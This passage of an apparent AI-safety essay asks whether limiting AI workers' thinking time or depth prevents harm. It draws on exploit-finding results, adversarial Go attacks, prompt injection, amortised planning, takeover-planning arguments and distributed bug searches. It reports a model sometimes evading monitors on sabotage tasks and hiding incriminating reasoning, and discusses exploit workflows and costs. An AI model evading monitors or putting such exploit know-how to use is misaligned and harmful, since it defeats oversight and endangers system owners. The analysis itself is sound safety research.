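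The 87 per cent success rate is for five tries, while a single run succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Each run cost $3.52, so the expected cost of a successful exploit was $3.52 / 0.4, or $8.80. This doesn't include the cost of discovering the flaw.

Eleven of the flaws were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have learned their descriptions in training. It exploited nine of them when given the descriptions. So removing knowledge of exploits from a model's training data would not be enough if the model could later read about them.

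Knowing about a flaw was also not always enough to exploit it. The nine other models that Fang and colleagues tested exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of the flaws it identified.

Models have become much better at exploiting known flaws since 2024. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws in the Linux kernel reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and the researchers asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded without further human help.

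Another of their tests shows how recently this changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

Known flaws remain useful to attackers because many machines go without the fix for some time. The fix can even help attackers, since comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. The attacker must still turn that information into an exploit, which Mythos Preview could often do.

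Tests on known flaws can overstate a model's skill because the model may remember the answer. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues moved to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about. If nobody has reported a flaw, a model can't have read a report of it in training. The other reason was that Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top score on many of the older tests. Carlini and colleagues accept that the model might have drawn on earlier knowledge for the Linux exploits, but they think this unlikely because it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days.

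An attack does the same harm to a machine's owner whether the model reproduced the exploit from its training data or worked it out, but the difference matters for predicting what the model could do next. Installing every published fix would stop a model that could only repeat known exploits. Mythos Preview's zero-days show that this is no longer enough, although they don't show how much the model relied on similar flaws in its training data.

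### How people learned to beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides a measured example of a search that took a lot of computation and whose result people could reuse. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond to any position.

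In an early attempt, the researchers found a trick that made KataGo end the game too soon, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule blocked it. They then searched again with the rule in place, using 2,223 days of graphics-processor time, about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The resulting attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was looking ahead far enough to be much stronger than the best human players. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

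Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. He then used it without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

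Lantz's *go lives* describes a 2026 match of ordinary play in which the Korean grandmaster Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, started with a two-stone handicap in his favour and beat KataGo in two games out of three. By contrast, a player who knew the pattern could give KataGo nine stones and still win, though the results aren't directly comparable because the versions of KataGo were different.

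Pelrine could also use the idea against other programs, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero, which is also superhuman. The trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero because it kept predicting its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. A person who understands why an attack works can adapt it in ways that copying the original moves would not allow.

Somebody can explain the strategy to a Go player in a few sentences, but carrying it out takes many moves, so it isn't itself a short harmful output. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness, although many people had used KataGo for years.

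### Defending Go programs against the pattern

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By the following May, the original attacker had lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo with a variation of the same attack, so the defence had made winning take more training but had not removed the weakness.

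Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The figures are the share of games the attacker won, with different amounts of looking ahead:

| Defence | Attacks found earlier | Newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | A few per cent | 90% |
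| Replacing the network with a transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers also took fairly little computation. The one that defeated the first defence used 8 per cent as much as the defence had. In the second case, the attacker used 26 per cent as much as was used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring strategy, and a human expert could repeat several of them. The different rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against.

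A test against old attacks can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined a transformer with the older type of network. On 24 recorded games, this lowered the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent, but nobody had trained an attacker to beat the new network.

According to KataGo's training site, the project began switching its main training to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that the switch alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

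Defending against a fixed attack took few resources in all of this work. A worker that remembered only the original strategy would probably fail against a KataGo trained to resist it. Someone would have to search for a variation, but others could then use it too.

### Sending the action to the worker

A worker doesn't need to remember a harmful action if somebody sends it one. An outsider can spend months on the search, often by practising on a copy of the worker, and then put the result in a message. The worker only has to copy or react to it, which takes almost no time.

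Christiano gives the example of a worker that fails when it reads "not playing solitaire". He also considered a worse version, in which thinking of the phrase is enough to make it fail. Nobody inside the group knows which phrase is dangerous, and the attacker may be cleverer than all of them, so a defence has to work without anyone discovering the phrase.

Christiano hoped that splitting the input would help. In meta-execution, a worker might receive only "the string with this list of characters" and a pointer to the list. It can have other workers divide the string into words and give each word to a separate copy. Other copies can work out that the sentence denies something about a person, and that what it denies concerns an activity, specifically a card game. The group can then understand the sentence although no worker has seen the three words together. To get the phrase to a worker, the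 attacker would have to make the workers write it to one another, even though they vary their wording. Christiano thought this would probably be quite a bit harder than sending the phrase directly.

He wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. If each round doubled the difficulty, 20 rounds would make an attack about a million times harder to find. But the process could remove only weaknesses that came from the people in the original group, and training a model to imitate the group after each round might add new ones.

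Splitting text into words doesn't help against an argument that persuades workers of something false, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested judging each step separately and then reviewing how the group reached its conclusion. He worried that an argument might convince both the workers and anyone who reviewed their reasoning, however many reviews they added. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds of review can make an attack harder than finding that argument. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that believing such an argument would be a mistake.

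Even if meta-execution could work on its own, which Christiano later ruled out, it would lengthen the search only for the first attacker. A phrase that took a million times longer to find could be just as short, and anyone who learned it could send it.

Limiting workers to very simple inputs also gives less protection if they remember a lot. The 27-bit, two-word inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe with are far too short to contain a 332-bit exploit, but picking one flaw from a catalogue of a million takes only 20 bits. Famous flaws also often have short nicknames. For example, a worker that knows the exploit for the 2016 Linux flaw "Dirty Cow" needs only those two words to identify it.

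Attackers now use a related method called prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a test that automatically rewrites these instructions until they get past the defence. If a developer trains a detector to recognise the rewritten versions, the test can search for new versions that the detector misses. As in Go, a fixed attack is much easier to block than an attacker who can respond to the defence.

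The strongest defences in these tests restricted where the agent could get the details of an action, instead of trying to recognise harmful text. For example, a payment tool might accept an account number only from the user's request. An attacker could still email the agent another account number, but the agent could not send money to that account. This defence works even if the number is easy to find and the agent has enough time to type it.

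### What recall cannot supply

A worker can only remember an action that someone has already found. If there is an undiscovered recipe like Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb, reading everything ever published won't reveal it directly. Someone still has to discover it, either through a long search or with enough skill to shorten the search.

Publication also helps defenders, who can read about a flaw at the same time as attackers and usually hurry to fix the most dangerous ones. A model's training data also ends some time before people use it, so many targets may have already blocked the exploits it can reproduce best. An attacker can get around this by sending the worker a newer exploit, possibly one they have kept secret.

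Recall also can't supply details that differ from one target to the next. Hellman's tables work only for the fixed message the attacker chose. If a system mixes a random 32-bit number into each password before hashing it, an attacker preparing for every possible number needs about 4.3 billion sets of tables instead of one. Trying passwords against one target still works as well as before, but the attacker has to start again for each new random number.

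The Linux kernel makes exploits harder to reuse by changing where its code and data are in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who knows how to overwrite memory may therefore need another flaw that reveals which location to overwrite. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine on which it already had an ordinary account. But after several thousand scans, the kernel's layers of defences had prevented it from exploiting any of the memory flaws it found that could be triggered over a network.

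Mythos Preview had less difficulty with a server running FreeBSD, another operating system. FreeBSD did not move its kernel around in this way, so an attacker could know the relevant locations in advance. The exploit still needed the server's identification number and the time it had started, which together had about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Mythos Preview found that the server would reveal its identity and approximate starting time to anyone who sent a certain standard request, so only a few guesses were needed. A worker that remembered the rest of the exploit but could not send that request would have about a one in four billion chance of guessing the combination on its first try.

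## How much search a trained model can skip

A remembered exploit may fail against a target that differs in one important detail. Skill is less limited because it also helps with unfamiliar cases, as practice on a thousand safes helps a safecracker open a new one.

A worker that searches when it makes a decision compares several actions for the current case and keeps the best. Training also compares actions, but across millions of other cases, and it adjusts the model's weights to make good actions more probable. The trained model may then output a good action for a new case straight away. A long search still took place, but it was done before the worker started. Researchers call this amortisation, after the accounting term for spreading one large cost over many years.

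The protection from a limit of 15 minutes, or of one forward pass, therefore depends on how far training can replace search. Board games offer some of the clearest measurements of this, because researchers can count the computation used for training and for each move.

### Replacing search with training in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 networks to play it using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. Before each training move, the program runs a tree search, which uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network learns to imitate it, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. Christiano's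 iterated amplification works in much the same way, with a person and their assistants in place of the tree search.

After training, the operator can choose how many positions the program examines per move. Jones tried searches of 1 to 512 positions on a nine-by-nine board, and compared equally strong programs that split their computation differently between training and play. A program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. This trade-off held down to a search of a single position, in which the network runs only once.

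Replacing a search of S positions therefore takes about

S^(1 / log10(15)) ≈ S^0.85

times as much training. For 512 positions, that is a factor of about 200. The program's owner pays for this once, and every move in every later game becomes cheaper. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. He pointed out that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up.

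A worker limited to one step may therefore do as well as a less trained worker that takes hundreds of steps. The limit still makes the worker weaker than it could be, because more search made a given network stronger. Hex is also unusually easy to practise, because the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a program can learn near-perfect play on this board in about three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength rises with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but we can't tell from that finding how much search the extra training replaces.

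### Strong chess without looking ahead

The best chess programs look ahead through many possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a 16-layer transformer to predict the evaluations.

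The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which requires a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved the rest by memorization.

To choose a move, the program still has to run the network about 30 times, once for each legal move, and then picks the move with the best score. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output the best move in a single run. In a comparison of small networks, this version solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for the version that scored every move. Much of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides one example of a best move but about 30 examples of scored moves.

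Better evidence about a single step comes from two programs that learned by playing themselves, AlphaZero's chess version and Leela Chess Zero. Each has a policy network, which suggests a move in one evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between these programs, with and without search, and their own:

| Player | Work per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | About 30 evaluations | 2299 | 95.4% |
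| AlphaZero, policy network only | One evaluation | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | One evaluation | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, the source of the judgements | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

With one evaluation, Leela Chess Zero was very strong by human standards and played about as well as the network that used 30 evaluations. But its rating was 566 points lower than with search, and under the usual rating formula a player that far behind scores about 4 per cent of the points in a match.

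The network trained on Stockfish's judgements also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It had no record of which plan it had started, so when several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between plans until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in these positions. A bounded worker with no memory could have the same trouble with a plan that takes many steps, even if each choice looked good.

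A network can still pick out the start of a long plan in one step. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network of similar size that found a famous manoeuvre by the English grandmaster Nigel Short, who walked his king up the board over several moves.

Ruoss and colleagues relied on a teacher that already played superbly and evaluated billions of moves. They think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Something similar is conceivable for exploits, because a computer can test whether an exploit works. But nobody has a program that reliably evaluates plans for taking over the world, or a large collection of successful plans to train on.

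### Roger's argument about takeover plans

In 2023, Fabien Roger argued that a language model could not use a single forward pass to find an effective plan to defeat humanity. A transformer can take about as many serial steps in a pass as it has layers. Roger expected the first AI systems able to do all cognitive work to have fewer than 2,000 layers, because he thought much deeper models would cost too much to train before 2030.

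He also thought that finding such a plan takes more than 2,000 serial steps, since even imagining one possible scenario takes many. He compared this with the brain, where a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and a person needs minutes to work out a complicated deception. That is more than 100,000 serial steps, even with billions of neurons working in parallel.

A model could skip the planning if training had given it a habit that happened to have the same effect as a takeover plan. Roger doubted this would happen, because takeover needs specific actions that one "can not simply stumble upon". Training would have to reward steps towards those actions, but a model that followed the first 1 per cent of a takeover plan would earn no reward for it. In Hex, by contrast, every game ends with a result the program can learn from. Roger expected models to pick up simpler habits that do earn rewards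 instead, such as telling people what they want to hear.

Roger gave a probability of about 20 per cent to a set of hypotheses that included this one, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives before 2030. The others were that such AI would have language models at its core, and that it would solve hard tasks by writing out its reasoning in English. The 20 per cent is for all the hypotheses being true together, so he must have thought it at least that likely that one pass is too short.

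Roger gave several reasons why he might be wrong about the forward pass. Developers might switch to designs with more internal steps, or find ways to train transformers with ten times as many layers. A few thousand steps might be enough, because a trained network could use them more efficiently than a brain does. And an AI that was radically better than people at hacking or manipulation might not need an advanced plan. He imagined one that hacked extremely well and otherwise behaved like the characters in a language model's science fiction about an AI takeover.

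### Counting serial steps

Roger's limit on the number of layers seems to hold for today's ordinary transformers. To measure it more exactly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network's calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. By this count, a forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 takes at most 4,490 steps in the smallest version they studied and 11,662 in the largest.

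*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives a formula for a standard transformer with L layers, which is roughly

L × (4 log2(d) + log2(S) + 17)

where d is the network's width, the number of values it holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 86 steps, so a model with 100 layers has a depth of 8,600. Doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. A model at Roger's limit of 2,000 layers would have a depth of 172,000, about ten times the highest figure for any open model that writes out its reasoning, which is 17,000.

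Other designs could exceed that limit quickly. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so the depth of its computation grows with the number of loops. If a model feeds its internal state back into itself a thousand times without writing any text, its computation is a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

Roger's view that planning needs depth also has some theoretical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a standard planning problem in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Computers can solve it in a reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures no network of low depth can solve it in general. Such results are about problems that grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how large a plan a particular model can handle, or how often a good guess would be enough. Leela Chess Zero, for example,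 often needs only one evaluation to find a move that other programs would find by searching.

Depth also doesn't measure parallel computation or stored knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with a design that has 91 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The larger network had over seven times as many weights in which to store knowledge, but its depth was 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma model.

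A lookup table could replace a worker limited to Christiano's hundred million inputs, and using it would take only a few dozen steps. Complexity theorists usually exclude such tables by limiting the size of the network, since a table of every possible input would be impossibly large, but a table of only the inputs that matter to an attacker might be a feasible size.

Training has no effect on these figures. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* treats this as an advantage, because a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. But a network with random weights has the same depth as one trained to play grandmaster chess, and teaching a model to do several written steps in one pass leaves its depth unchanged. A low depth can rule out a long calculation within one pass, but it doesn't show whether a trained model still needs that calculation.

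### What models can answer at once

Tests of trained models address that question more directly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) found that, without chain of thought, leading models such as GPT-5.5 could complete tasks that take a person up to about three minutes. By Roger's comparison with the brain, three minutes is 180,000 serial steps, while 2,000 steps is only two seconds of thought. The number of steps a person needs is therefore a poor guide to the number a trained network needs. This supports Roger's doubt about the comparison, though short questions are much easier to practise than plans for defeating humanity.

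The three-minute figure was soon out of date. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the tests on OpenAI's new model. The suite has 37 sets of tasks, 31 of which need only a short answer. The instructions told Astra to give its final answer as the very first token, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning. The share of correct answers rose sharply on some tasks and hardly at all on others:

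| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten sets of tasks, which made its limit hard to estimate. A curve fitted to the short-answer results put the limit at tasks that take people two and a half hours, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Other choices of imaginary tasks gave typical estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

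The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which fits a British government estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years.

The limit varied widely between sets of tasks. Among the 16 sets that gave a usable result individually, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. That median leaves out the tasks Astra found easiest, so it is probably too low overall. With this much variation, a worker's time limit measured in human minutes could be far too generous for one task and far too strict for another.

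With the imaginary tasks included, Astra's limit is 19 minutes if it has to be right half the time, but about a minute and a half if it has to be right 80 per cent of the time. The shorter limit is reassuring if the danger is a single decision, but less so when a system makes thousands of calls, because even a small chance of success per call may then be enough.

Astra still often fails questions that require recalling several facts in a row. In one test, it had to think of the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30 per cent. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70 per cent. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through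 Albert Einstein's birthplace, the score fell to 20 per cent. Someone who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes.

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* considers it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. Even a tripling of depth would be a smaller increase than the rise from 3 minutes to at least 15, so Astra may also be making better use of each step.

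Models can also do better with extra text that contains no reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the depth formula, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, adding meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised the model's score from 45 to 51 per cent. Models from before 2024 had not benefited from this. With 500 counting numbers added, Astra scored about 12 percentage points higher on competition mathematics, but its score on another test fell.

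The network processes the extra tokens in parallel and can use them for calculations that help with the answer, although they add no layers. Limiting a worker to one token of output therefore doesn't fix how much it can compute, because a longer input allows more parallel computation.

A model that can do more in one pass also has less need to write out reasoning that people could read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

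### Exploit skill without direct training

Roger's claim about rewards depends on which skills training can teach without directly rewarding them. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview can find exploits even though Anthropic did not explicitly train it to, which would be unexpected if models acquired only the skills that training rewards directly. They attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

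Mythos Preview produced much more serious crashes than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a test on open-source programs. Several models were each run once on about 7,000 places where outside data enters the programs, and the worst crash from each run was graded from tier 1 to tier 5, the most serious. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced only one crash that reached tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 by taking complete control of ten programs that had all the latest fixes.

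This counts against a simple version of the reward argument. A model doesn't need a reward for the first 1 per cent of an exploit if it gets rewards for reading code, predicting what a program will do and tracking down errors, because writing an exploit uses all of these skills. This also makes Roger's last doubt more serious, since hacking was one of the skills he thought might let an AI take over without an advanced plan.

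But "not explicitly trained" describes Anthropic's aims, and ordinary programming practice covers much of what an exploit needs. In the same way, a model could practise parts of a takeover plan, such as breaking into computers or persuading people. Choosing the right parts and putting them in the right order is harder to practise, because no test shows whether the whole plan would work. The exploit results show that skills can carry over to related tasks, but not how far.

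Defenders of bounded workers can reply that Mythos Preview did not find these exploits in one pass. In a typical attempt, it read the source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this as needed, sometimes with a debugger. OpenAI similarly states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI let each model use up to 2.5 million tokens, which could mean millions of forward passes.

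I find no way around this reply on the present evidence.

The results show that skill can shorten a search for exploits, but none shows a model finding a new exploit in a single pass. Astra can, however, write ordinary commands in a single pass. It scored 85 per cent on a test of turning plain-English requests into shell commands, the kind of output that wiped PocketOS's database.

Jones's exchange rate gives a rough estimate of how much more training a model would need to skip the remaining search, although nobody has shown that the rate holds outside Hex. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, and cutting that to one run would take about 350 times as much training. If that run wrote 100,000 tokens, cutting those to a single token would multiply the required training by about another 18,000.

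Progress could be much faster than this, since finding exploits is different from playing Hex and developers also find better ways to train. One sign of faster progress is that Mythos Preview produced many more working Firefox exploits than Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview still worked as an agent that could write code, run it and try again.

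## Searches divided among many bounded workers

The thousand-run search that found the OpenBSD crash is far too long for one forward pass, or for a person with 15 minutes. But a group of workers can carry it out without any member doing the whole search, if each looks in one place and a later step keeps whatever they find.

Programmers ask AI models to look for bugs in a file every day, so neither the worker nor anyone reading its instructions has much reason to object, as they might if the job were trying 90 codes on a safe. Whether the search does harm depends largely on who gets the final list of bugs.

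### A search through 10,000 files

Suppose one of a program's 10,000 files contains a serious flaw, and a different worker reads each file for one cent. The worker who reads the flawed file has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, and each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there.

A single worker with a randomly chosen file would find the flaw about 6 times in 100,000. All 10,000 workers together would find it 60 per cent of the time, and their reading would cost $100. They would also raise about 500 false alarms. If an expert charges $5 to check each one, that adds about $2,500, or 25 times the cost of the reading.

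With N files, a reading cost of c per file, a false alarm rate of f and a checking cost of v per alarm, one sweep costs about

N × (c + fv)

If the workers notice the flaw with probability d, and each new sweep is independent of the last, the expected cost of finding it is

N × (c + fv) / d

A cheaper way of checking alarms makes a big difference. Suppose a second group of workers looks at each alarm for ten cents, rejects 95 per cent of the false ones and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones, and the expert checks what is left. Or suppose a program can test each alarm automatically for one cent:

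| Who checks the alarms | Cost of one sweep | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | $2,600 | 60% | $4,300 |
| Other workers, then an expert | $275 | 54% | $510 |
| An automatic test | $105 | 60% | $175 |

The formula doesn't include the time limit on each worker, so a shorter limit makes the search harder only if it lowers d or raises f.

### One file per worker

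Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file to keep the agents from finding the same bug hundreds of times. Before the search, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. Another agent then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which filtered out genuine bugs that hardly anyone would run into.

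Rating the files reduces N. If the flawed file is in the top tenth, the group can find it with a tenth of the work. But the group may never read a flawed file that has a low rating.

These agents were only loosely bounded, since each could run and debug the program at length. The security company AISLE tested much weaker workers. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how small models were given only the function that contained a flaw and some background. AISLE sells security tools, so it gains if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's best model.

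One test used a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, in which the system copies network data into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits. All eight models detected the flaw. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight identified the whole chain of mistakes, and another called the code "robust".

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Corrected code is an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the flawed version. But if workers raised false alarms that often on every file, the sweep of 10,000 files would produce more than 6,000 false alarms.

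Those tests left out the search, because Fort had already picked the right function. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a follow-up that included it. AISLE's scanner, nano-analyzer, gives every file to a small model without planning where to look. One call writes a short security briefing on the file, and another uses the briefing to look for bugs. Further calls try to refute each finding, using text searches of the rest of the code. AISLE used GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered, for most of the work. The model was so unreliable at formatting its answers that AISLE had to write a lot of code to read them.

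Fort ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel, which has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Each file took about a minute, so a single worker would have needed 24 days, but the scanner handled many files at once and finished in ten hours. Model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on known flaws came to less than $100, or under a third of a cent per FreeBSD file. This total doesn't include the reviewers' time.

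Hundreds of findings survived the model's own filtering. With help from AI coding assistants, the reviewers checked only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the kernel as Mythos Preview's flaw. FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, though whether anyone could exploit it seemed to depend on how the machine was set up. Nobody knows how many of the findings the reviewers didn't check were real bugs.

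So a group of very weak workers found unreported bugs in code that experts had been reading for decades. But Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's main system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

### The same flaws with a plain prompt

Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws in code, got much worse results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models on the same OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, with eight attempts at each and little more instruction than to find the vulnerability. When the models received the whole file, none of the 80 answers was fully correct. Most of them did much better with only the relevant function. For three of the models, the table shows how many answers out of eight put the right function first and gave a substantial part of the explanation:

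| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AISLE and Semgrep both tested GPT-5.4 on the whole FreeBSD file. It found the flaw in all three runs of AISLE's scanner, but in only two of Semgrep's eight attempts. With so few runs, luck could produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. If luck wasn't the cause, the gap must come from how the companies used the model and scored its answers.

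AISLE's scanner gave the model a briefing on the file and worked examples of common bugs, neither of which Semgrep supplied. It also made a list of findings for each file and filtered it afterwards, so the right bug could appear anywhere on the list. Semgrep counted only the first bug the model named. In seven of its eight whole-file attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function only after a wrong one, so it scored zero. A group that checked every item on the list could have found the bug in all seven attempts.

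The scores also depended on the standard for a correct explanation. Gemini identified the type of bug in the FreeBSD function all eight times, but it scored zero in the table because it left out a detail about how the attacker's data gets through. Even without that detail, a worker who reported "this copy can overflow" would have told an attacker where to look.

Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts for the isolated functions revealed how the flaws worked, and that confirming a flaw is much easier than discovering one. This is a fair objection to those tests, since Fort told the models that the attacker controlled the length of the FreeBSD data. It applies less to the kernel scan, where every file got the same general prompts.

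Neither company showed that small models could turn what they found into a working attack. Mythos Preview's full FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort told the small models about the size limit, none proposed splitting the attack this way. Several proposed other ways around the limit, which nobody tested.

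Exploits are also harder to divide among workers. Thousands of workers can read different files without waiting for one another, but the later steps of an exploit depend on what the earlier ones achieved. A group can still develop an exploit if each worker leaves notes for the next, but then they have to work one after another.

### Repeating the searches

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether models could rediscover six flaws that Anthropic had linked, or seemed to have linked, to Mythos Preview. Each model received the file containing the flaw and had up to 15 minutes for each stage, but could not change or attack the running system. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, at a total cost of about $61. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. The models often settled early on something else in the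 file that looked like a bug and missed the actual one.

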